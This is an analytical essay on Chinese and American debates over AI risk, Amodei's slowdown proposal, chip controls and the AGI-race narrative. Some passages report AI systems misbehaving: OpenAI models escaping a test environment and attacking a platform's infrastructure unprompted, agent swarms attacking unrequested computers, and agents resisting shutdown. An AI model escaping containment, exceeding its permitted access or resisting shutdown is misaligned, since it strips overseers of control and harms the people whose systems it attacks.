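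Lee admits that the map is imperfect. The industry ministry helped issue the labelling rules, and the CAC supervises the standards body behind China's AI safety framework. Lee places the science ministry, which helped issue trial rules on ethics reviews, in a third, smaller group that worries about frontier risks, along with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and some academics. Lee thinks this group has far less authority than the other two. All these bodies answer to the same Party leaders.

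The CAC's record also makes Lee's division less clear, since the agency loosened its generative AI rules in 2023 when leaders wanted growth. Lee's two sides are probably best read as pressures that every ministry feels to different degrees.

Her account of companies is more convincing. A Chinese developer can lose its business this year if its model gives a politically sensitive answer, so it will find it hard to prioritize a catastrophe that may never happen. That can be true even if nobody at the company thinks the catastrophe is impossible.

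### Chen Yixin's six risks

Lee's main evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by the CAC. The table lists Chen's six categories in their original order, taken from a Chinese summary of the essay. The last column shows whom or what he blames.

| Category | Chen's examples | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up conflict | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
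| 2. Cyberattack | AI that finds software flaws, writes malware and links attacks together | Some countries and organisations |
| 3. Espionage and leaks | Automated data-gathering; sensitive data typed into foreign AI products; insecure agent tools | Foreign spies, careless Chinese users and faulty software |
| 4. Technological monopoly | Trade blacklists, export controls, closed-source models | Countries that hold a lead in AI |
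| 5. Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear liability, outdated laws | The technology and the people who deploy it |
| 6. Warfare | AI in intelligence, targeting and command, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Military rivals |

Chen says more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026. He fears that cheap, mass-produced falsehoods will reach them as part of a "cognitive war", which he calls a direct threat to China's political system and ideology. Lee cites the essay's example of a convincing fake of a senior leader that spreads quickly and sets off unrest.

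Under the second heading, Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a new phase in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI. News of American capabilities has plainly reached the ministry, and he takes it seriously. He worries about who might use such models against Chinese infrastructure, but does not discuss whether their makers can control them.

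The fourth category best supports the view that Beijing uses safety language for its own ends. Chen lists American restrictions on chips and technology as a risk of AI development, on the same footing as cyberattacks, though they are a grievance about trade and power.

Chen's remedies follow the same pattern. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, and a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. He also asks for research on chips and software and for faster legislation on AI, and he opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers". Lee's summary also lists stronger Party leadership and tighter management of data and online information. None of these measures would slow development. In the essay's opening, as translated by Cowhig, Chen describes innovation as the primary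 driving force and security as the baseline requirement.

Western commentators treated the order of concerns as significant. Catherine Thorbecke, in a Bloomberg column reprinted by Jewish World Review, noted that social stability came first and human extinction did not appear. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), published in the French journal Le Grand Continent, concluded that the Party worries most about keeping political control.

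The order of Chen's six categories may reveal less than they think. Chen invokes Xi's doctrine of "holistic national security", which makes political security the foundation of every other kind, and a minister of state security would probably begin there whatever his subject. His omission of loss of control (*shikong*) is more revealing, because he borrowed language from the July 2026 Shanghai speech in which Xi called for measures against it.

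Even so, the essay is evidence of only one ministry's views. Twelve days earlier, Wang Lihong, a cybersecurity official at the CAC, had presented a different list of five risks, as the news site Jiemian reported in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("CAC: AI currently faces five main security risks"). Lee cites the same briefing as a sign that the CAC's latest governance framework recognises loss of control and the use of AI in biological attacks. The CAC, whose magazine printed Chen's essay, therefore had a broader view of the risks than he did.

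### Could the state pull the plug?

China's lack of alarm about runaway AI comes partly from confidence in the state. In *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The New York Times, 2026), Lily Kuo writes that Beijing might deal with a rogue system by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. In *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), Lin (2026) reports that people in China regard the fear of losing control as a purely American problem.

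The confidence has some basis. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, the authorities cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months. Few democratic governments could do that, and a similar shutdown might well contain an AI failure that officials noticed early and could trace to one place. The threat of arrest also gives developers a reason to be careful, but also to hide accidents.

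But answering a warning about loss of control by saying that the state would stop the system assumes that people still control it. Officials would have to notice the problem, find every copy of the system, and accept the consequences of shutting it down. A system with its own goals might make each of these steps harder.

In August 2026, for example, *People's Daily* published a piece by one of its writers, Meng Fanzhe, about an incident at OpenAI in which models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the infrastructure of an open-source AI platform. He stressed that nobody had instructed them to do it. If the models had left working copies on the platform's machines, switching off OpenAI's machines would not have been enough to stop them.

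Meng then praised the platform's engineers for investigating the attack with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that they ran on their own computers. He meant this to promote open models, but it also shows that copies of Chinese systems already run in places where Chinese officials cannot shut them down.

Beijing wants AI in factories, hospitals and city government, and the more these depend on it, the more harm a blackout would do. Chinese specialists also do not seem to count on being able to turn AI off. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, writing in the Financial Times in November 2026, describes a new framework from China's main AI standards body that responds in part to cases of AI agents resisting attempts to turn them off.

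### The reply: both concerns can be real

Sacks accepts much of the sceptics' evidence. She calls Party control and censorship central to Chinese AI regulation, quotes Chen on cognitive war, and says the government reviews new models mainly to check that they follow the content rules. But she rejects the conclusion that China cares only about protecting the Party. She often hears this claim from Western commentators, and opponents of new American safeguards use it as an excuse.

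Sacks's best evidence is a report on frontier AI risks, published in September 2026 and linked to the CAC. It covers attacks on power, transport and health care, as well as a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. It recommends evaluation before deployment and monitoring afterwards. She thinks a reader could at first mistake it for an American or European memo.

She also points to rules that protect people more than the Party. New requirements for companion chatbots, meant to prevent self-harm and suicide, worried Chinese companies so much that some withdrew their products from app stores. Even here, she argues, regulators often respond to public anger because the Party has to look responsive to stay in power. Taxi drivers in Wuhan, for example, got the leadership's attention by protesting against Baidu's driverless cars. The Party's interest in staying in power can still lead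 to real safety rules.

Safety concerns and China's own priorities often appear in the same text. A Xinhua commentary of 19 July 2026 on Xi's Shanghai speech repeated his demand that AI stay under human control and warned that AI could run out of control and turn against human well-being. A few paragraphs later, it repeated his complaint about countries that stretch the idea of national security, which is aimed at American technology controls. Meng's article similarly treats the OpenAI incident as a genuine loss of control, then uses it to promote Chinese open models and Beijing's plan for a world AI organisation. He could believe the warning and also see that it helps China's case.

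Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control". The question matters a great deal to anyone the Party censors, but it is not evidence that the Party's fear of uncontrolled AI is insincere, because a party that insists on controlling everything has its own reason to fear AI that nobody controls.

This reply refutes the claim that Beijing's safety language is only a cover for other priorities. It gives much weaker support to the idea that fear of runaway AI changes what officials do, and the sceptics still have better evidence on that question.

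### Evidence that would separate concern from convenience

More speeches will not settle whether Chinese officials use safety language out of concern about AI's risks or to serve China's other priorities. An official with either motive could have written the *People's Daily* theory article of 1 December 2026, which called safety and controllability an increasingly important condition of AI's high-quality development.

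Binding rules are more informative, and so far they mostly address familiar harms. In September 2026 the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng reviewed them for *Guangming Daily*. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January, calls in general terms for stronger AI risk monitoring and safety supervision. Network operators that neglect their security duties can be fined up to 10 million yuan if the results are especially serious. The more detailed rules Zou describes cover faked faces and voices, labels for synthetic content, and compensation for damage to reputation or privacy.

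The scope of future rules would be a good test of this view. The 2023 regulations cover AI products offered to the public. A regulator who cared mainly about political speech would have little reason to inspect a model that runs only inside a laboratory, because the public doesn't see its output, but one who feared loss of control would want to inspect it, especially after the OpenAI models escaped during an internal test.

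This view would also be weaker if the CAC delayed the release of a Chinese model that passed every political question but resisted shutdown or gave real help with a biological weapon. Beijing would then be giving up some speed for a kind of safety that does nothing for censorship, which would be hard to explain as convenient wording. Frank coverage of a serious failure at a Chinese laboratory would also be stronger evidence than Meng's article, since the Party loses nothing by discussing an American accident.

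The authorities have commissioned a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents, which Meng mentions, and it may provide a closer test. If it deals mainly with data leaks and misused permissions, it will fit Chen's list. If it requires developers to prove that their agents stop on command and stay inside a test environment, the case for sincere concern will be much stronger.

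## The view in Beijing that Western warnings serve to hold China back

Many Chinese commentators suspect that Americans use safety language to pursue other aims, as Western sceptics suspect of Beijing. Anthropic often warns about the dangers of advanced AI and also wants to keep advanced chips out of China. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide slowdown and for restrictions on China in the same essay, and the suspicion turned into a public quarrel.

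The view that Western warnings serve to hold China back predates the essay. When the United States and China were about to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year break, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) treated the warning as a signal of Beijing's biggest concern. Such an account does not commit the government to anything, but it can raise a complaint that diplomats may not want to make themselves.

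### The exchange of September 2026

The Axios report of 8 September, on three Anthropic researchers' fears of extinction, reached Chinese readers within two days through *Global Times*. In Cowhig's translation, nothing in the Chinese summary suggests that the researchers had a hidden motive. Also on 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was "acting responsibly".

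That week the FBI and two other American agencies had already accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and said that many companies used the technique, Castillo and Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*.

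In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, in the OpenAI incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines.

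Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, to check whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI."

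Amodei also warned of "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China took the lead. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes him asking Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Amodei also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres in other countries. Yet he acknowledged that pacing AI development globally would require China's cooperation.

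Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's essay. On 13 September, *Global Times* published an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), the newspaper said Amodei's true agenda was to curb China's AI development and exclude China from global governance. The editors may have taken the phrase from Western coverage. In June, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, from the technology news site The Decoder, had used it about an earlier essay. But Chinese officials have complained of America's "Cold War mentality" for decades, so the editors could easily have come up with the phrase themselves.

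President Trump rejected the slowdown that same weekend. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, said the United States was ahead of China, and added that "whoever wins AI wins". The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that he called fears of extinction a "hoax" a few days later.

On 14 September a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, about Amodei's essay. Guo said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Several Western accounts treat this as a dismissal of the slowdown, or of the warnings behind it, but Guo may have been dismissing only fear of China. According to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the question concerned Amodei's claim that a Chinese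 advantage would threaten American national security. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), also in Global Times, instead describes his remark as a response to the "slow down" narrative. The narrower reading fits his words better, since he listed fearmongering alongside confrontation and competition and did not deny any particular danger from AI.

Stan also reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America is pursuing technological hegemony. Castillo and Chan mention the ministry only in connection with distillation, so its remark may have been about that earlier dispute rather than the essay.

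### The argument in outline

*Global Times* is a poor guide to official policy, but its articles that week brought together many Chinese analysts. Their argument, combined with those of Chinese scholars and officials, runs roughly as follows:

1. The Americans who warn about AI also lobby to keep advanced chips from China.
2. A slowdown preserves the advantage of whoever is ahead, and the Americans are ahead.
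3. Washington has already used "national security" to justify blacklists and export controls, and could use AI safety in the same way.
4. Closed American models, which outsiders cannot download and inspect, themselves threaten Chinese infrastructure.
5. Therefore the warnings serve to hold China back, and China should not slow down in response to them.

The conclusion could mean that Americans invented or inflated the danger in order to hold China back, or that their remedy would hold China back even if they sincerely believe in the danger. The second claim needs much less evidence, and *Global Times* tends to treat evidence for it as proof of bad faith too.

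### Motives and chip controls

The premise about lobbying is true of Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) testified to a Senate committee on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, and in the one it preferred, American policymakers had tightened export controls further.

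This view is not true of everyone who warns about AI. Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, who have warned of human extinction from Beijing, are very unlikely to be lobbying for American export controls. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow AI development. Those rules would restrict their own employers first.

*Global Times* also suspected a commercial motive. Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, seeking $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, suggested that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like "responsible leadership". The newspaper also listed Anthropic's commitments to spend on computing power, including more than $100 billion to Amazon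 over ten years, and noted that the company had not slowed its own work. Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, argued that established companies could afford more testing and outside audits, while smaller competitors would struggle to.

Liu's point is reasonable, and it applies to many kinds of regulation. Criticism of the mismatch between Anthropic's words and its spending is also fair, because a company can let evaluators into its building without slowing down. The share sale is a weaker explanation. A company preparing to sell shares would not want AI stocks to fall, and an Associated Press headline on 14 September reported that they had plunged after the calls to slow the industry.

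A warning can be accurate even if the motive for it is entirely selfish. An investigator could find out whether AI agents attacked the wrong computers in July, or whether AI is speeding up AI research, without knowing anything about Anthropic's share price. *Global Times* also questions only the Americans' motives. It reports that Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Restrictions on distillation or on open models would hurt the Chinese developers, so they have a commercial reason to dismiss the warnings.

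Amodei told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that chip controls and caution "aren't really opposed". He said that if the United States and China were evenly matched, the economic and military value of AI would make it rational for both to keep advancing unless there was very strong evidence of danger. Anthropic similarly said in its May paper that successful engagement with China on safety was most likely if America kept its advantage in computing power. This position is coherent, and a person could hold it sincerely, but it makes China's disadvantage a condition of safety, which is close to what *Global Times* accused him of.

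### Who gains from a slowdown

The Chinese argument is strongest on this point. Suppose China's developers need six months to match today's best American models, and then both countries halve their rate of progress. The gap in ability stays the same, but China needs a year to match those models. If both countries stopped completely, the gap would become permanent.

A slowdown by American companies alone would instead give Chinese developers a chance to catch up. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what would happen if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. Chip controls would ease this dilemma by holding China back while American companies restrained themselves. The News International reports that some analysts already regard the controls as a form of pacing that America has forced on China. It also quotes Amodei's goal of keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies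 as large as possible". A Chinese reader could object to that goal as stated, without suspecting the essay of a hidden purpose.

Salib (2026), a Western writer who wants a deal, argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not agree to pacing if it leaves China permanently in second place. He also thinks the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might give China a reason to negotiate, but it would also confirm much of what *Global Times* says about American intentions.

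Chinese experts disagree about the size of the American lead. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the overall performance gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 per cent. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, believes that China's progress has made American firms nervous enough to want everyone else to slow down. Others are more cautious. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor of American studies at Fudan, points out that the makers of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, admit in their technical report that it still lags behind the strongest American models.

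*Global Times* took the argument too far when it turned to American politicians. On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China. Qi's experts concluded that the companies asking to slow down and the officials refusing had the same aim of containing China. Both groups may want America to stay ahead, but if slowing down and speeding up both count as containment, no American policy on the pace of AI could be evidence against the theory.

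### Blacklists and closed models

In her August interview, a month before Amodei's essay, Cai describes the long record of US measures behind the premise about "national security". During Trump's first term, Washington added Huawei to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The Biden administration extended controls from individual companies to the whole process of building advanced AI. It restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022, and added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment and software in 2024. Officials called this a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies, but Cai says the range of controlled technologies kept growing. In Trump's second term, Washington also wants other countries to adopt American chips, models and standards, and it has reportedly considered banning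 large Chinese models.

This history gives Beijing good reason for distrust, whatever one thinks of Anthropic. Xi's complaint in July about countries that overstretch the idea of national security shows that he shares this distrust. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the resulting problem to the Associated Press: if the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of the most advanced AI while limiting Chinese access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

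But Washington did not need AI safety as an excuse for these controls. It imposed them without China's consent, mostly on military and strategic grounds. A safety argument might help it persuade reluctant allies to join in, but an agreement to compare test methods or report accidents would give Washington no new power over China's supply of chips.

Beijing also has some reason to worry about American models themselves, a concern Chen Yixin raised in his September essay. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions a report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations, "presumably against China and Iran." Chinese officials who read that will find it hard to see Anthropic as a neutral adviser on safety.

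However, this premise partly undermines the argument against a slowdown. If American models can attack Chinese power grids, limits on American laboratories would make China safer. The threat gives China a reason to reject limits on its own models, which it may need for defence, but also a reason to want an agreement on how both countries use AI. Cai suggests that the two countries discuss a rule against using AI to attack hospitals, power grids or nuclear facilities.

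### Replies from people who take the risk seriously

Western advocates of cooperation have proposed several ways around this dispute, some of which drop the slowdown. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that America has a national security interest in working with China on AI safety even if it does not trust China, share its best models or slow its own development. This avoids the Chinese objection about who stays ahead, but gives up the extra time that Amodei considers essential. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) still proposed discussing pacing at the September talks, starting with a way to define urgent safety concerns and with shared research.

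Thorbecke wanted the talks kept separate from economic competition, so that neither side could trade chip access or tariff relief for promises on safety. A similar separation has worked in arms control between enemies, but it is harder here because Washington is withholding chips that Chinese developers need to train advanced models. Thorbecke also thought Silicon Valley should tone down its "fearmongering" if it did not intend to act on its own warnings.

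Some Western critics accept that AI is dangerous but share part of Beijing's complaint. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another and prompt it to respond in kind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

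Chinese experts who take the risk seriously have mostly treated it separately from American motives. Zeng Yi's case for slowing down appeared in *People's Daily* eight months before Amodei's essay and does not depend on whether Anthropic is honest. Cai is more suspicious of Washington and expects no cooperation for now on core model technology, training data or advanced chips. She still supports limited cooperation on testing, including tests of whether AI agents depart from human objectives, and a system for notifying the other side of serious accidents.

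Even the *Global Times* argued in its editorial that excluding China from global innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Its editors evidently thought readers would take this danger seriously, at least when it was presented as Washington's fault.

### Rejecting a slowdown while issuing warnings

Beijing issued its own warnings in the same month that it rebuffed Amodei. Chen's essay appeared on 13 September, the day before Guo spoke. The week after Amodei's essay, China published the third edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to the researcher Gabriel Wagner, the framework covers risks from autonomous agents, cyber threats from the most advanced models, and self-improving AI. Self-improving AI was also Amodei's first reason for slowing down. Wagner told The Guardian that the two sides had "more common ground than people might assume".

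The warnings and the refusal are compatible, because an official can accept that a danger is real and still reject a particular remedy. Monitoring systems, standards and new laws let Beijing decide what Chinese companies do and how fast. Global pacing would require China, while it is behind, to accept limits that other governments could verify. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia describes AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, which has spent years narrowing the gap and does not want to jeopardise that work. Local governments are offering AI businesses funding and cheaper rent, and the current five-year plan depends on spreading the technology quickly.

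Trump's response gave Beijing a simpler reason to refuse. Amodei runs a company, and the American president had already rejected his proposal in public. If China had accepted, it would have been offering to restrain itself when Washington had promised nothing in return. Its refusal in September is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer a formal American offer, especially one that also limited American laboratories and did not depend on keeping chips out of China.

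## The argument over whether the AGI race is an American invention

When Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", he assumed that China was trying to win the same thing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see little sign of that so far. They find no secrecy or technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race, and China does not act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States.

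Few people deny that the United States and China compete. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin calls the competition real and the risks genuine, but he questions the narrative of an AGI race, including its conclusion that America's only rational choice is to go as fast as possible while keeping chips from China. Critics of this narrative think it describes the ambitions of American laboratories better than Beijing's. Its defenders reply that China is already a serious competitor, or soon will be.

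### How the story grew

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race began that year. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded to the plan with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, which presented the contest as at least as important as the space race.

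The Chinese plan may have drawn partly on American reports. The Obama White House had issued reports on AI in October 2016, nine months before the plan, and the plan's introduction mentions that major developed countries were bringing out AI strategies. Its drafters evidently had foreign examples in mind, but no one has shown that they took any particular goal from the American reports. If they did, American officials who reacted to the plan were partly reacting to American ideas.

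The 2030 goal, set in 2017, was about AI in general, but Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly recast it as a goal about AGI that same year. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer recounts, he warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. That is one person's judgement of Altman's motives, but no such project had come to light by 2025, when Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke looked at the evidence in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China.

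In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, an official American body chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and the government to tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, worked at the commission. *Wired* later named him, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan among the people behind the October 2022 chip controls.

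It is not yet clear how much concerns about AGI influenced those controls. Triolo (2025) argues in *A Costly Illusion of Control* that in 2021 and 2022 a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to a worry that China might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". But Transformer places the strongest fears of AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. Those fears therefore explain the later tightening better than they explain the first rules, which military concerns were enough to explain.

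In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that the United States and China would race to superintelligence. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Altman had reportedly attributed such a project to Beijing before the commission recommended one for the United States.

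The Trump administration kept the story of a race but changed the goal. The first line of its AI Action Plan of July 2025 puts the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance", yet several of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that ran on American technology. By that measure, selling chips to China could help America win, and the administration later allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips there under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite those sales as evidence that Washington has not consistently raced either. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counts looser export controls among the developments that Aschenbrenner did not expect.

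### The case that Americans projected their own goal

Ó hÉigeartaigh gave this view its best-known label in a paper called *The most dangerous fiction*. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argues that the race to AGI is mainly among American companies. He calls the story of a Chinese rival seeking lasting dominance through superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

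In their essay, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubt AGI is close, and that China's leaders have not made it a national target. Beijing wants AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state AGI project on the American model would need. The government's "AI+" plan, released in August 2025, a month after Trump's Action Plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

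Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, thinks the misreading is partly cultural. He told Transformer that Americans tell a heroic story about AGI, in which one laboratory reaches a frontier and humanity enters a new era. He does not see that kind of "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, the Beijing safety organisation, gives a more practical explanation. Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so betting everything on scaling would make little sense. China's advantages are its factories, its data from particular industries and its large supply of mid-level talent. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan similarly describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

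Ng's explanation also shows a weakness in the case, because if a shortage of chips keeps Chinese laboratories from racing, they might start once they have more. The evidence that China is not racing is also stronger for the government than for companies. Thompson mentions a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appeared devoted to building AGI. The economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe.

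This case also has fewer independent sources than it seems. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the paper that Rendall and colleagues quote, and he co-wrote both the essay in The Wire China and the study on which much of the Transformer article is based. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, which he wrote with Heeks, reviews a wider literature and puts less of the blame on companies. It finds that the framing came largely from officials and policy commentators who regard AI, with its civilian and military uses, as central to national security. Americans could therefore have exaggerated the race without technology companies persuading them to.

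### The case for a real contest

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI". He expected it to wake up as AI revenue grew, software engineers' work became automated and American companies built trillion-dollar computing clusters. Evidence that China is not racing to AGI now does not refute him, because he was forecasting how its leaders would react, not claiming that they were already racing.

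He thought China would have the means to compete. Huawei's chips gave perhaps a third to a half of the performance per dollar of equivalent Nvidia chips, which he did not think would prevent China from competing. The largest training clusters would need about 100 gigawatts of power, and in ten years China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China could also steal the algorithms, or even a finished model, from American laboratories with poor security.

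The possibility that China will start racing towards AGI late matters even to people who doubt that it has been racing so far. Thompson cites an interview with Dean Ball, who helped draft the Action Plan, as an example of experts insisting that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that it was not devoting serious money and computing power to AGI, but adds that this certainty is weakening. A late start could be more dangerous than an early one because Beijing would suddenly realise how much it might lose, with little time to catch up and none to build trust with Washington.

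Amodei's argument depends even less on what China wants. He fears powerful AI in the hands of any authoritarian government, whether or not its leaders set out to build AGI. In 2024 he proposed an "entente" of allied countries that would advance quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer the benefits of AI to authoritarian countries that became democratic. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, he told ChinaTalk that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones able to make models at or near the frontier. He thought this made export controls "even more existentially important". Anthropic argued in May 2026 that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that Altman also believes a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI first.

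In Sheehan's paraphrase to Thompson, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent believes that if America loses AI to China "it's all over", because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and leave the country permanently subservient. Bessent has also written that the real threat to AI safety is letting any other nation set the global standard.

This case is convincing on one point, which is that China's future choices matter even if it is not racing today. American policymakers would be foolish to assume that it never will. But an American race is justified only if there is both a capable rival and a finish line worth a great deal of risk to reach first.

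### The argument from decisive strategic advantage

That finish line is decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could overpower every rival. Aschenbrenner gives the fullest argument for it:

1. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, it will quickly improve itself into superintelligence.
2. Billions of superintelligent researchers will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.
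3. A country with a lead of a year or two, or perhaps only months, will then be able to disarm any rival, including one with nuclear weapons.
4. China's leaders will try to get there once they understand this, and they have the means.
5. A Communist Party with that power could dominate other countries and make its rule at home permanent.
6. The United States must therefore get there first, with enough of a lead to slow down if safety requires it.

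Aschenbrenner models the third premise on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner has to explain how superintelligence would overcome an opponent that does. He suggests that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that got through.

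Sheehan accepts that the two countries face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which both might be better off slowing down but neither wants to do so alone. But he doubts the third premise. He told Thompson that people who work on nuclear security "have a very hard time getting behind that idea."

Their doubt is easy to understand, because an attacker would have to find almost every submarine and mobile launcher at nearly the same time, using methods nobody had tried in war. A few surviving warheads could still destroy the attacker's largest cities. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such an attack even if superintelligence planned it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, when armies also depend on factories, energy, minerals and logistics. China has a great many factories,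 which are needed to make drones and interceptors.

Aschenbrenner's own argument also gives reason to doubt that a lead would last. If China can steal a finished model, as he fears, an American advantage might disappear in weeks. He proposes locking down the laboratories, but the advantage would then depend on security that he considered very poor in 2024.

None of this proves the third premise is false. Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They also point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

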